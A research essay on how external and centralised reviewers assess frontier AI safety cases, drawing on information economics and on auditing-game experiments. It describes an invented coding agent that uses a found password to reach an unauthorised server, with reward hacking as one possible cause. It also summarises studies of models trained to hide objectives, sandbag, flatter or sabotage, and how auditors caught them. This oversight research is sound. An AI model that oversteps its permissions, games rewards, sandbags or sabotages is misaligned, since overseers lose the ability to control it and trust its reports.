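# External and centralised review of frontier AI safety cases: what reviewers can and cannot see

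## Safety cases, their reviewers and the context they need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, began more recently. Some of them instead write risk reports, in which they periodically describe the risks their models pose and explain why they judge those risks acceptable. A risk report works much like a safety case, since both end in the claim that the remaining risk is tolerable.

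Having outsiders check such claims is appealing because a developer gains from an early release and colleagues who work closely together tend to share blind spots. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. But outsiders start at a disadvantage, because a model's behaviour depends on its training, the software around it and the people who use it, and the company holds most of the records of these things. Context information is what a reviewer must know about training, tools, permissions, monitoring and use to interpret what a model does.

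### The parts of a safety case

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Other industries followed after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in the older method, which counted a plant as safe if its design followed the rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how safety cases might be applied to AI. In its scheme, the developer writes the case before a major decision, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. The system counts as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

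Suppose a developer wants its own engineers to use a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands without a person directing each step.

- Claim: the agent will not make a damaging change to the company's live systems that no person has approved.
- Argument: the agent can reach only a test copy of the software, a monitoring program halts suspicious commands, and an engineer must approve each change before it goes live. Besides, the agent has a good record of staying within its limits.
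- Evidence: the configuration of the test copy, the results of 600 trials in which testers tempted the agent to overstep, the monitor's hit rate on planted attacks, and the approval log.
- Stated setting: one version of the model, one set of tools, and use by the company's engineers only. A new tool or further training voids the case.

According to Buhl and colleagues, the reviewer has to ask whether the smaller claims, if true, would establish the main one, whether the evidence supports each smaller claim, and whether the assumptions about the setting are reasonable. The reviewer should also repeat some of the tests. In the invented case, that means finding out whether the test copy really has no route to the live systems and whether 600 staged temptations resemble an ordinary week's work, because the document doesn't contain either answer.

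How much a reviewer needs to know beyond the safety case itself depends on which of four types of argument, as listed by Buhl and colleagues, it uses. An inability argument is that the model is too weak to cause serious harm. A control argument is that safeguards would stop it from doing so, a trustworthiness argument is that it reliably behaves harmlessly, and a deference argument is that other AI systems have vouched for it. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to use inability arguments and later ones to need the other types, for which there were no well-established methods of gathering evidence in 2024. A reviewer can partly check an inability argument by testing the model. A trustworthiness argument is harder to check because a model may behave well in tests for reasons that do not hold elsewhere, so the reviewer also needs to know how training produced the good behaviour.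 Reviewers are therefore likely to need more context as models become more capable.

Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases reduce harm in the industries that use them, although most practitioners think they do. They also cite critics who believe that safety cases create false assurance.

Feakins and colleagues, who write from within safety engineering, make the more basic criticism that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case when design begins and maintain it until they decommission the system. Most work on frontier AI, they argue, justifies release only once the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that it is safe to deploy. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are fit to fly because of choices engineers made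 throughout development, with the bird-strike test as one step among many. Without that history, a case can become what safety engineers call paper safety, a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases partly because other industries use them successfully, but Feakins and colleagues add that this success supports using them for AI only if developers also adopt the methods behind it.

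The criticism is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who advise developers to start the case early and update it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but call the treatment brief. The aircraft comparison is also limited, because an engineer can explain why a stronger blade survives a bird, whereas even developers lack a comparable understanding of how their models work. A complete history of training decisions would therefore not by itself show that a model is safe. The criticism still matters a good deal for reviewers. In Feakins and colleagues' sample argument, the controls on each hazard fall under development, deployment and the period after deployment, and the evidence for development includes the filtering of pretraining data. Reviewers cannot assess that argument without development records, which they may never think to request if the case they receive is built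 on final tests.

### External, centralised and embedded review

External review is review by people whom the developer does not employ. In centralised review, one body reviews many developers or sites, in place of separate local reviewers. Embedded assessment is external review by evaluators who work inside the developer, with access to its systems, staff and documents. These terms involve three separate questions: who employs the reviewer, how many developers the reviewer serves, and how close the reviewer gets to the work. Discussions of oversight often conflate them, as if independent reviewers always had a wide remit and worked at a distance.

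External review can be decentralised, as when a university group checks one model for one developer. Critics of centralisation worry about a single body that reads documents from far away, but a centralised reviewer could also work on site, for example as a national agency with inspectors in every developer's offices.

Buhl and colleagues observe that more independent reviewers, such as an ethics board, may have less time and less hands-on experience with frontier models than an internal safety team. An auditor that serves many developers can compare them and spread good practice, which Brundage and colleagues count as a main benefit. However, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator with several clients could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one company to its competitor.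 A developer that fears this has a reason to tell a shared reviewer less.

Companies can also embed auditors. Brundage and colleagues describe a "low-tech pathway" to stronger assurance, in which auditors join the company's circle of trust with company devices, confidentiality duties and clean rooms (closed environments for reading sensitive material). This needs no new technology, but it puts auditors in daily contact with the people under review. That seems to make the safeguards Brundage and colleagues want for auditors in general even more necessary, such as disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before anyone moves between auditor and developer.

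### Where a model's behaviour comes from

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that what a frontier system can do depends on prompting, the tools engineers connect to it and its interactions with downstream systems. These all come after training. A reviewer who wants to explain a system's behaviour therefore has seven places to look, and different people hold the evidence for each.

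| Where behaviour can arise | What it contributes | Evidence that would reveal it | Who normally holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, the text and code from which the model first learns | Knowledge, and patterns of conduct that the model can reproduce | Data inventories, filtering records, early checkpoints (saved versions of the model) | The developer's pretraining team; data suppliers hold a part |
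| Later training and its reward signals | A tendency to repeat whatever earned a high score, shortcuts included | Scored training attempts, the graders (programs, models or people that assign the scores), checkpoints from before and after, interviews with task designers | The developer's training teams |
| System prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request | Goals, limits and priorities | The full text and its version history | The developer for its own products; the customer for products built on the model |
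| Harness and tools, the software that gives the model instructions, memory and means of action | The information that reaches the model and the actions open to it | Source code, tool descriptions, logs of tool calls | The developer's product teams, or the customer |
| Permissions | The files, accounts and networks within the agent's reach | Access settings, password and key records, network logs | Security and infrastructure staff; the customer's administrators; cloud providers |
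| Monitoring | Interruptions of some actions, and gaps through which others pass | Alert thresholds, alert logs, records of how staff responded, staff interviews | The developer's safety and security teams; some customers |
| Users and tasks | Requests and conditions that no test included | Usage logs, complaints, incident reports | The developer, within privacy limits; customers and users |

The developer holds nearly all the information in the upper rows. Customers hold a growing share further down, and the developer may not know how a customer has set up an agent. Knowledge is also divided among teams within a single company. The person who wrote a grader has probably never read the network logs, so a reviewer who interviews only one team gets only that team's part of the explanation.

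An audit can be right in every detail about what it examined and still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens. Auditors may examine the flagship product but not a riskier internal model. They may test a configuration that the developer later changes, for instance by enabling a tool or relaxing a filter. They may find each component safe when the combined system is not. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window can still do damage inside a harness that links many tool calls. And they may certify a well-guarded public interface while the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are less well protected. In all four cases, the auditors lack information about how the audited object relates to the rest of the company, and more testing of that object would not provide it.

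### One transcript, three causes

Suppose the coding agent from the invented safety case is asked to fix a failing build. It finds a password in a configuration file, uses it to log in to a second server not mentioned in the task, and changes a setting there, and the build passes. Nobody authorised the login. The transcript contains the task, the commands and a line of written reasoning in which the model states that the setting on the other server blocks the build and the password gives access to it.

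One possible cause is that the grader in later training gave full marks whenever a build passed, without checking how, so attempts that went around an obstacle scored as well as genuine repairs. If so, the reviewer should expect similar conduct wherever the direct route is blocked, and the agent's good record of staying within limits loses its value as evidence. The remedy is to improve the grader and retrain the agent.

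The instruction may instead have been ambiguous. The system prompt told the agent to use any resource in the workspace, but its author was thinking of files. If so, the model followed a defensible reading. The developer can rewrite the instruction and look for the same wording in its other products, and the rest of the safety case may still hold.

The engineers may instead have misconfigured the test environment. They meant to seal it off and told the agent in the task description that everything within reach was part of the exercise, but they accidentally left a working password and an open network route. In that case, the incident is weak evidence about the model's tendencies. But it disproves the claim that the agent can reach only a test copy, both for this model and for any other that runs in the same environment.

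If each cause would have produced the transcript with about the same probability, then by Bayes' rule reading it barely changes the odds between them, and the reviewer needs other evidence. To test whether the reward signal was responsible, the reviewer needs the grader and the scored attempts. A checkpoint saved before that stage of training would also help a lot. If the earlier version stops at the boundary and the later one does not, under identical conditions, there is reason to suspect the training in between. To test whether the instruction was responsible, the reviewer needs the exact prompt and a second run with clearer wording. The network logs, the access settings and the engineer who built the environment would settle whether it was sealed.

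Someone who can only query the model might manage the second run, provided the developer also shares the harness. Even a clean result leaves doubt, because an agent that respects the boundary under clear wording may still have learned from its rewards to exploit loose wording, in which case two of the causes operated together. The developer also has a commercial reason to blame the test environment, since the model can then still be sold. Without the logs, a reviewer cannot tell whether that explanation is correct or merely suits the developer.

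### Levels of access

The usual terms for access cover only the model. With black-box access, a reviewer can send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access lets the reviewer see the whole model, including its weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer).

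The lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access are not fixed. Charnock and colleagues say that black-box access sometimes includes the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Brundage and colleagues put the chain of thought under grey-box access in their glossary, but list it alongside black-box access when they describe their lowest level of assurance. They also count training data as part of white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put it in a separate category, model information, with deployment settings, internal test results and details of safeguards. Under this narrower definition of white-box access, a reviewer could have all of the coding agent's weights without having seen the grader. An agreement to provide "white-box access" therefore guarantees little about context unless the parties list what that access includes.

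Access to documents and staff fills much of the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts types of access into six groups in a table, and only one, system access, involves handling the model: querying it, running versions with few safeguards, fine-tuning it and inspecting its internals. Another group, system information, includes system prompts, checkpoint histories, training documentation, evaluation logs and records of computing use. The governance and process group includes board minutes, approval emails, signed statements by management, and interviews with executives and with the staff who run a process. The remaining groups cover attendance at meetings and step-by-step observation of a workflow, complaints and correspondence from outside, and public material. The table also includes casual conversations with employees, which is reasonable because people often mention in passing what they would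 not write in a report.

Brundage and colleagues combine these types of access into four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months querying several versions of the model and reading a limited set of internal documents, and they rely on the company's statements about training. Such an audit can expose glaring failures, but the auditors take most of the company's claims at face value. At the next level, they spend months on the audit, see samples of training logs and parts of the training data, and interview staff across several functions, so they can compare written policy with practice in the areas they sample. The two highest levels, which add continuous monitoring and eventually protection against deliberate deception, were not yet feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026. For the coding agent, auditors at the lowest level would probably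 receive a statement from the company that its graders penalise unauthorised access. Auditors at the next level could check that statement against the training logs if their sample included the relevant training run.

In practice, access fell short of even the lower end of this scale. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few received early or privileged access. Charnock and colleagues propose their own three access levels, which pair deeper access to the model with fuller information about it. This pairing makes sense because the evaluator of the coding agent needs the model to repeat the incident and the records to interpret the result.

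Some evidence will stay out of the public version of a safety case whatever the parties agree. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) draws on a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to covertly pursue its own aims. It advises developers to say that the missing evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. The review itself should be a repeated exchange of challenges and answers, so that reviewers can ask for missing material before they spend effort on the details.

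This helps with evidence that somebody has written down and can identify as relevant. It helps less with an engineer's sense of which test is weakest, and Buhl and colleagues suspected that some tacit knowledge would be difficult to convey even if the law required developers to share information. The question for external and centralised review is therefore which parts of the context reviewers do not get, and whether fuller disclosure, deeper access or working inside the company can provide them.

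## Why information is lost between developer and reviewer

Long before AI, economists studied the reviewer's problem in planning boards, banks and large firms. They found two reasons why knowledge fails to reach the person who decides. Some knowledge is hard to write down, even if its holder is willing to share it. The holder may also gain by slanting or withholding knowledge that would be easy to pass on.

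### Knowledge that is hard to pass on

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked whether a central board could run an economy. He conceded that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that they would lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine stands idle or whose skill an employer is wasting. Such facts could reach the board only as statistics, which lump together items that differ in location or quality, even when the right decision depends on those differences. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should make decisions that depend on local facts.

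Suppose testers report that the coding agent from the invented safety case overstepped its limits in 6 of 600 trials, or 1%. That rate counts every trial equally. The engineer who built the trials may know that only 40 resembled real work and that 5 of the 6 failures were among those 40, which makes the relevant failure rate 12.5%. A reviewer could work this out from the individual trials, but would first have to suspect that they differ.

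Hayek's remedy is harder to apply. He expected local decision-makers to learn what they needed to know about the rest of the economy from prices, but no price reflects the risk of an AI model. He was also writing about scattered knowledge and said little about conflicts of interest. A developer is the local decision-maker for its own model, but it profits from a release whose harms would fall partly on others. Hayek's argument that local knowledge matters because circumstances keep changing does apply, since developers and customers keep changing a model's tools, prompts and permissions after any review.

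Stein (2000), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, defined this kind of knowledge more narrowly. Information is soft if only the person who produced it can directly verify it. A loan officer who has worked with the president of a small company may come to believe that the president is honest and prudent, but cannot prove this to a superior. A mortgage application rests on hard information, such as tax returns, which anyone in the bank can check. Stein later wrote that his notion of soft information follows Hayek's.

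Stein was mainly interested in how this affects people's incentives. In his theory, division managers all want as much capital as possible, so they would call their projects good whatever they had learned, and the chief executive cannot rely on what they say. Someone who runs a small independent bank can act on what they find out. A loan officer who works for a large bank in Little Rock may do the research and then see the money go to Tulsa, and an officer who expects this does less research. Hard information reverses the result, because managers who can prove their case to a superior have a reason to investigate more. Stein also expected staff in hierarchies to put too much effort into documentation and too little into soft information.

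That last prediction seems the most worrying for safety reviews. If approval depends on what a distant reviewer can check, a safety team does best by producing scores and reports, and an engineer has less reason to investigate an odd result that would be hard to prove. The paper safety that Feakins and colleagues warn about could arise this way even in a company where everybody works hard. The analogy is imperfect, because engineers also need to understand a model to make it work at all. The line between hard and soft information can also shift. Stein noted that credit scoring was already turning soft information about small businesses into hard information, and automatic logs of tool calls do much the same for AI agents.

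### Reports from a developer with something to gain

Suppose the developer could express everything it knows. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender whose interests differ from those of the receiver who will act on the message. The message has no direct effect on either side's payoff and the receiver cannot check it, which economists call cheap talk. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. The best such report is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

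In the standard example, the true risk θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The reviewer chooses an estimate a, which determines how tightly the model will be restricted, and the public loss is the squared error, (a − θ)². The developer knows θ exactly but wants the estimate to be b lower than θ. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's MIT course (2024) works through the opposite case, in which the informed party wants a higher estimate, and the arithmetic is the same.

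Suppose the developer wants the reviewer's risk estimate to be 0.05 below the true risk (b = 0.05). If the reviewer took reports at face value, a developer with a true risk of 0.60 would report 0.55. A reviewer who expected this would add 0.05 back, the developer would then subtract 0.10, and so on until the reviewer could learn nothing from exact figures. Broad grades can still be informative, because a false grade would often move the reviewer's estimate further than the developer wants.

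The grades hold only if a developer exactly on the border between two of them is indifferent as to which it reports. This makes each interval longer than its higher-risk neighbour by 4b, or 0.2. At most three intervals fit between 0 and 1, because with four the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.2. "High" then covers risks from 0.87 to 1, "medium" those from 0.53 to 0.87, and "low" everything below 0.53. The reviewer's best response is the midpoint of the reported interval, and the average loss is about 0.0159. The most reassuring report, "low", is therefore the least informative because it covers more than half of all possible risks, while a report of "high" is fairly precise.

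With no information at all, the reviewer would choose 0.5, for an average loss of 0.0833. If the developer made the decision itself, it would always pick an answer 0.05 too low, for a loss of only 0.0025. A reviewer who ignored the report and investigated directly would need a typical error below 0.05 (an error variance below 0.0025) to do better than the developer's own decision. To do better than relying on the developer's report, the reviewer could have a typical error of up to about 0.13.

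| Gap in preferences (b) | Loss if the developer decides | Grades in the best report | Loss if the reviewer decides on that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 7 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 3 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 2 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 2 | 0.0608 |
| 0.30 | 0.0900 | 1 | 0.0833 |

At a gap of 0.3, only one grade remains, so the report carries no information. Leaving the decision to the developer then results in a loss of 0.09, and the loss would be smaller even if a reviewer who knows nothing made the decision.

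These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has estimated b for a developer, and the even spread of risks is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple. The squared error also treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad. For risks that could kill people, most of us would weigh underestimates more heavily, which would make the developer's own decision look worse than it does in the table.

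The developer loses from vague reports too. At b = 0.05, its expected loss is 0.0184 under the three-grade report, compared with 0.0025 if it could guarantee that it would report the exact truth. Before it knows its results, a developer should therefore want a way to make its reports checkable, though it may well change its mind after a bad result.

Wolitzky also covers a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that suggests a better way for reviewers to question developers. A seller has two goods and wants to sell one, but doesn't care which. The buyer has no reason to believe praise of either good, but can believe the seller about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By analogy, a developer that would call all its safety tests sound might still answer honestly when a reviewer asks which is the weakest. The analogy fails if the developer cares which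 test it names, for example because the weakest one concerns its most profitable product. Wolitzky also doubts whether the seller would still be honest if its preferences changed slightly.

### When the informed party should decide

In the table, leaving the decision to the developer works better at every gap except the largest. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a decision-maker does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by asking for the agent's report, provided that the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's own uncertainty. In the example, delegation is better up to a gap of about 0.29. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

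Dessein's result does not by itself justify self-regulation or show that a regulator should lack the power to block a release. He compares delegation only with talk, and a reviewer who can inspect has a third option. His agent also has its information from the start at no cost, while a developer has to pay for its tests and can choose to run few of them.

*A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov, 2011) changed that assumption by making the expert pay for each trial. Delegation was then best only in a fairly small middle range of conflict between the expert and the decision-maker. When the conflict is smaller, the decision-maker should ask for a report, and when it is larger, do the research directly. Reports did better than in Dessein's setting because a decision-maker who sees how many trials the expert ran can threaten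 to ignore a report based on too few, and the expert responds by running more. The draft is marked as preliminary and its results on costly research come from calculations with at most 100 trials, so I would not rely on the exact ranges. Still, the mechanism gives reviewers a good reason to ask how much testing supports a conclusion and how the developer decided when to stop.

According to the same draft, an expert who has run n trials will report the exact number of failures if b is no greater than 1/(2(n + 2)). At b = 0.05, this holds for up to eight trials. The reviewer's average loss after eight honestly reported trials is 0.0167, hardly worse than the 0.0159 when the developer knows the risk perfectly. Nearly everything the better-informed developer knows beyond what eight trials would show is therefore lost before it reaches the reviewer.

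Dessein also identified cases in which it is best to give the decision to an intermediary, which bears on embedded assessment. At a gap of 0.3, the developer can tell a neutral reviewer nothing. If an assessor working inside the company has come halfway to its view, and now prefers an answer 0.15 below the truth, the gap between assessor and developer is small enough for a report with two grades. When the assessor decides, the total loss is 0.0658, with 0.0433 from the remaining uncertainty and 0.0225 from the assessor's own leaning. This is lower than the loss when either the neutral reviewer or the developer decides. Giving up some independence can therefore improve the decision, if developers speak more freely to people who partly share their outlook. An assessor with a leaning of 0.3 would make the same decision as the developer.

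Intermediaries inside the company may also help. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a case where a junior official reports to a minister through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering can make the junior more forthcoming, and for some degrees of conflict this works better than delegation. An internal safety team that leans towards caution might have the same effect on engineers whose reports it passes to an outside reviewer. Stein preferred fewer layers when information is soft, so an extra layer is probably more useful when engineers are reluctant to share what they know than when they have trouble proving it.

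### Evidence that a developer can show or withhold

Much of the evidence a reviewer needs, such as logs and scored training attempts, is hard for the developer to fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from verifiable disclosure, in which the sender may withhold information but not lie. It also examines the intermediate case, in which lying is possible but costly. Signed statements by management are an example of this case if false statements carry a penalty.

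*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argue that withholding verifiable evidence does not work against a sceptical audience. Suppose every developer has a test result that reveals its true risk, again spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the reviewer assumes that silent developers have average risk, every developer with a result below 0.5 will publish it. Those still silent then average 0.75, so developers with results below 0.75 publish too. This continues until only the worst result stays hidden, and the reviewer can infer that result from the silence.

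Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed why this fails when the audience doesn't know whether the evidence exists. Suppose there is a 75% chance that a developer ran the test, and a developer that didn't run it can't prove that. The process now stops early, with developers publishing results below two thirds and the rest staying silent. Half of the silent developers are hiding a bad result, with an average risk of 0.83, and the other half have no result, with an average risk of 0.5. The reviewer can't tell them apart, so it must treat them all as having a risk of 0.67. A developer hiding a result of 0.95 is therefore judged safer than it is, while those with no result are judged riskier than their average.

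A reviewer who has never seen a list of the developer's tests, checkpoints and training runs cannot tell a missing result from a withheld one. The easiest useful access to grant may therefore be a complete inventory of what exists, even if much of the material stays confidential. The same problem gives a more specific reason to follow the advice in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that developers should say when evidence exists that they cannot publish. Developers sometimes withhold harmless results to protect trade secrets or security, so even with an inventory, reviewers could not assume that a withheld result is unfavourable when that explanation is plausible.

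### Blind spots, capture and comparison

The basic theories assume that the developer knows the truth. If its own estimate has an error variance of 0.01, the expected loss from its decision at b = 0.05 is 0.0125 instead of 0.0025, and a much less accurate outside investigation becomes worth having. Outsiders help most when their mistakes differ from the developer's. Averaging two independent estimates with equal error variance halves that variance, whereas a second opinion from a colleague with the same blind spots adds little.

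These theories also assume that reviewers understand whatever they receive. In practice, a reviewer who has never trained a large model can learn little from a training log and may have to ask the developer what it means. The reviewer is then relying on the developer's unverified account instead of hard evidence.

The theories also assume that interests are fixed. The assessor who leaned halfway towards the developer's view was useful because that bias was known and did not grow. Daily contact with the developer could increase the bias without anyone noticing, a known risk with examiners stationed inside banks.

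Lastly, the worked example has one developer and one decision, so it leaves out what a central body learns by comparing cases. Hayek thought that the person on the spot also needs information about the wider picture. A body that reviews many developers would know which tests are routine. If it learned that 99% of comparable developers run the test in Dye's example, rather than 75%, it could infer a risk of 0.91 from silence instead of 0.67, and developers would benefit from hiding far fewer bad results. It could also check a developer's earlier reports against later incidents. A local reviewer who knows one company very well might not know that the missing test is unusual.

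## What testers find with more and with less access

A reviewer who wants evidence they can check has to decide whether to request the weights, the training data or more time. Researchers have studied this choice with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team looks for the flaw without knowing what it is. The first team knows the flaw, so it can score the second team's findings.

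### The hidden-objective experiment

The best-known game is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to exploit known errors in a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model. Three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the team that failed had only black-box access through an API (a programming interface), while a team with the weights and training data succeeded. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data.

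This is only limited evidence for deep access. The losing team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure can't show which of them it needed. There was also only one such team. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. The hidden objective also concerned a fault in the scoring of answers, which is the kind of thing one would expect to see in training data. Training data would be little help with the coding agent's login if the cause was a badly configured test environment.

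Human teams can't play the same game twice, and expert auditors are too scarce to recruit many teams. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, therefore describes replaying the game with AI agents as auditors. An agent with chat, interpretability tools (which read a model's internal activity) and a search tool for the training data found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so much of the gain could come from trying more often.

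The interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning, which supports the original result. But the agents' success rates are a poor guide to what human auditors would achieve with the same tools, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, and they sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't.

### Better tools or better use of them

AuditBench is a much larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent ordinary chat access plus at most one extra tool, and counted a run as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

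The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and all three were black-box. In one, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. In another, called text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. The tools were effective because a second AI model supplied many varied prompts. The way the agent used its access mattered more here than the access itself. When it had to operate the same three techniques by itself, it did no better than with chat, and it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

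Tools that read or alter the model's internals had mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on those trained most thoroughly against confession, they lowered it by almost four points. One reason was that the agent didn't always understand what the tools showed. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a tool pointed to internal features related to competitive programming, and the agent then asked generic questions about coding puzzles. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) suggests another reason. A model may be able to refuse a direct question without calling up its secret, which would leave little in its internals for the auditor to read. In those experiments, internal tools did better than reading only inputs and outputs but worse than some other techniques.

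These findings are consistent with the hidden-objective result, because no tool in AuditBench gave the agent the training data. One of the best tools may have worked by recovering some of it. One model had a planted behaviour of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the agent made this model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the model treated such users. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of this model and 14 of 16 on another, although it rarely succeeded by chat alone. A reviewer with the training transcripts could have read about those users directly.

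The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The easiest group of models had learned it from documents that described it, and with the best tool the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on this group. The hardest group had learned it from conversations that demonstrated it. On this group, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool was more than 2.1 percentage points better than chat.

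This affects how much a clean audit should reassure a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, that chance falls to 12% if the audit's success rate is 86.6%, but only to 44% if it is 22.2%. The two reports would look identical, and a reviewer who doesn't know how the developer trained the model can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

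### Access to training and knowledge of training

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a game in which auditors looked for models that were sandbagging, or performing below their real ability on tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the five models used. Two were sandbagging. The other three were harmless, though some had odd habits that could arouse suspicion, so auditors could miss a sandbagging model or wrongly accuse a harmless one. A team of three or four auditors had the weights of all five.

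In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' transcripts, vary prompts and inspect their internals, but could not train them. It judged one model correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the sandbaggers. A probe, a simple detector that reads a model's activations, correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but it also gave false alarms, and the team didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

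The second phase added 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single worked example restored its full performance, and the team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared one harmless model. But it lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagger, because it had no time to try the method on the one task where that model underperformed. The final score was two out of five, still worse than guessing. In their later analysis, Taylor and colleagues thought that more training runs would probably have caught the second sandbagger and cleared another model.

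The rules also barred the auditors from learning how the models had been trained or trying to identify the original model behind each one. One of the harmless models was a copy of a small public model, padded to look larger, and the auditors put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. A developer's training records would have corrected that mistake in minutes. The ban made sense for a test of detection methods, but the game therefore measured what auditors can do when they have the weights but no contextual information.

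Some newer evidence supports letting auditors train a model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a small amount of extra training on a fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviours even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. Its tests were in controlled settings and did not compare the technique with other auditing methods.

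### An auditor who knows the company

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to a test of company knowledge. Researchers at Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to tell them apart. He classified all five correctly with the help of an automated auditor, which had produced about 2,100 test conversations per model.

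The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were lost among thousands of other conversations, many of which showed unrelated bad behaviour. Bowman had the experience and access to find them by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Hayek expected this kind of information to be lost when a central board receives only statistics.

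Treutlein and colleagues did not establish that an insider is needed, because they had no outside auditor for comparison. They also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide. The saboteurs misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. But sabotage was mostly confined to Anthropic's work, so an auditor who couldn't imitate that work might have seen much less of it. The researchers warn that the saboteurs should be hard to distinguish from harmless models without data from the relevant settings.

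More background doesn't necessarily produce better tests. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) examines how the context given to an automated auditor affects what it elicits. In one comparison, with 20 conversations per auditor, an auditor with access to a real codebase scored slightly lower on average for realism (7.40) than one without it (7.82).

### What more access can replace

Goyal and colleagues varied access, data and computing power together, and found that the value of each depends on the question. They trained small neural networks as auditors. When these auditors measured whether simple classifiers treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped far more than seeing the classifiers' internals. This is unsurprising, because the answer depends on the average of the outputs.

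In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the classifier's response to a different input. This task comes closest to the case of a developer with something to gain from cheating. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no answer did no better than chance, however many queries they had, while those who saw the internals improved steadily as they made more queries. Faking one answer is easier than faking all the intermediate values that lead to it.

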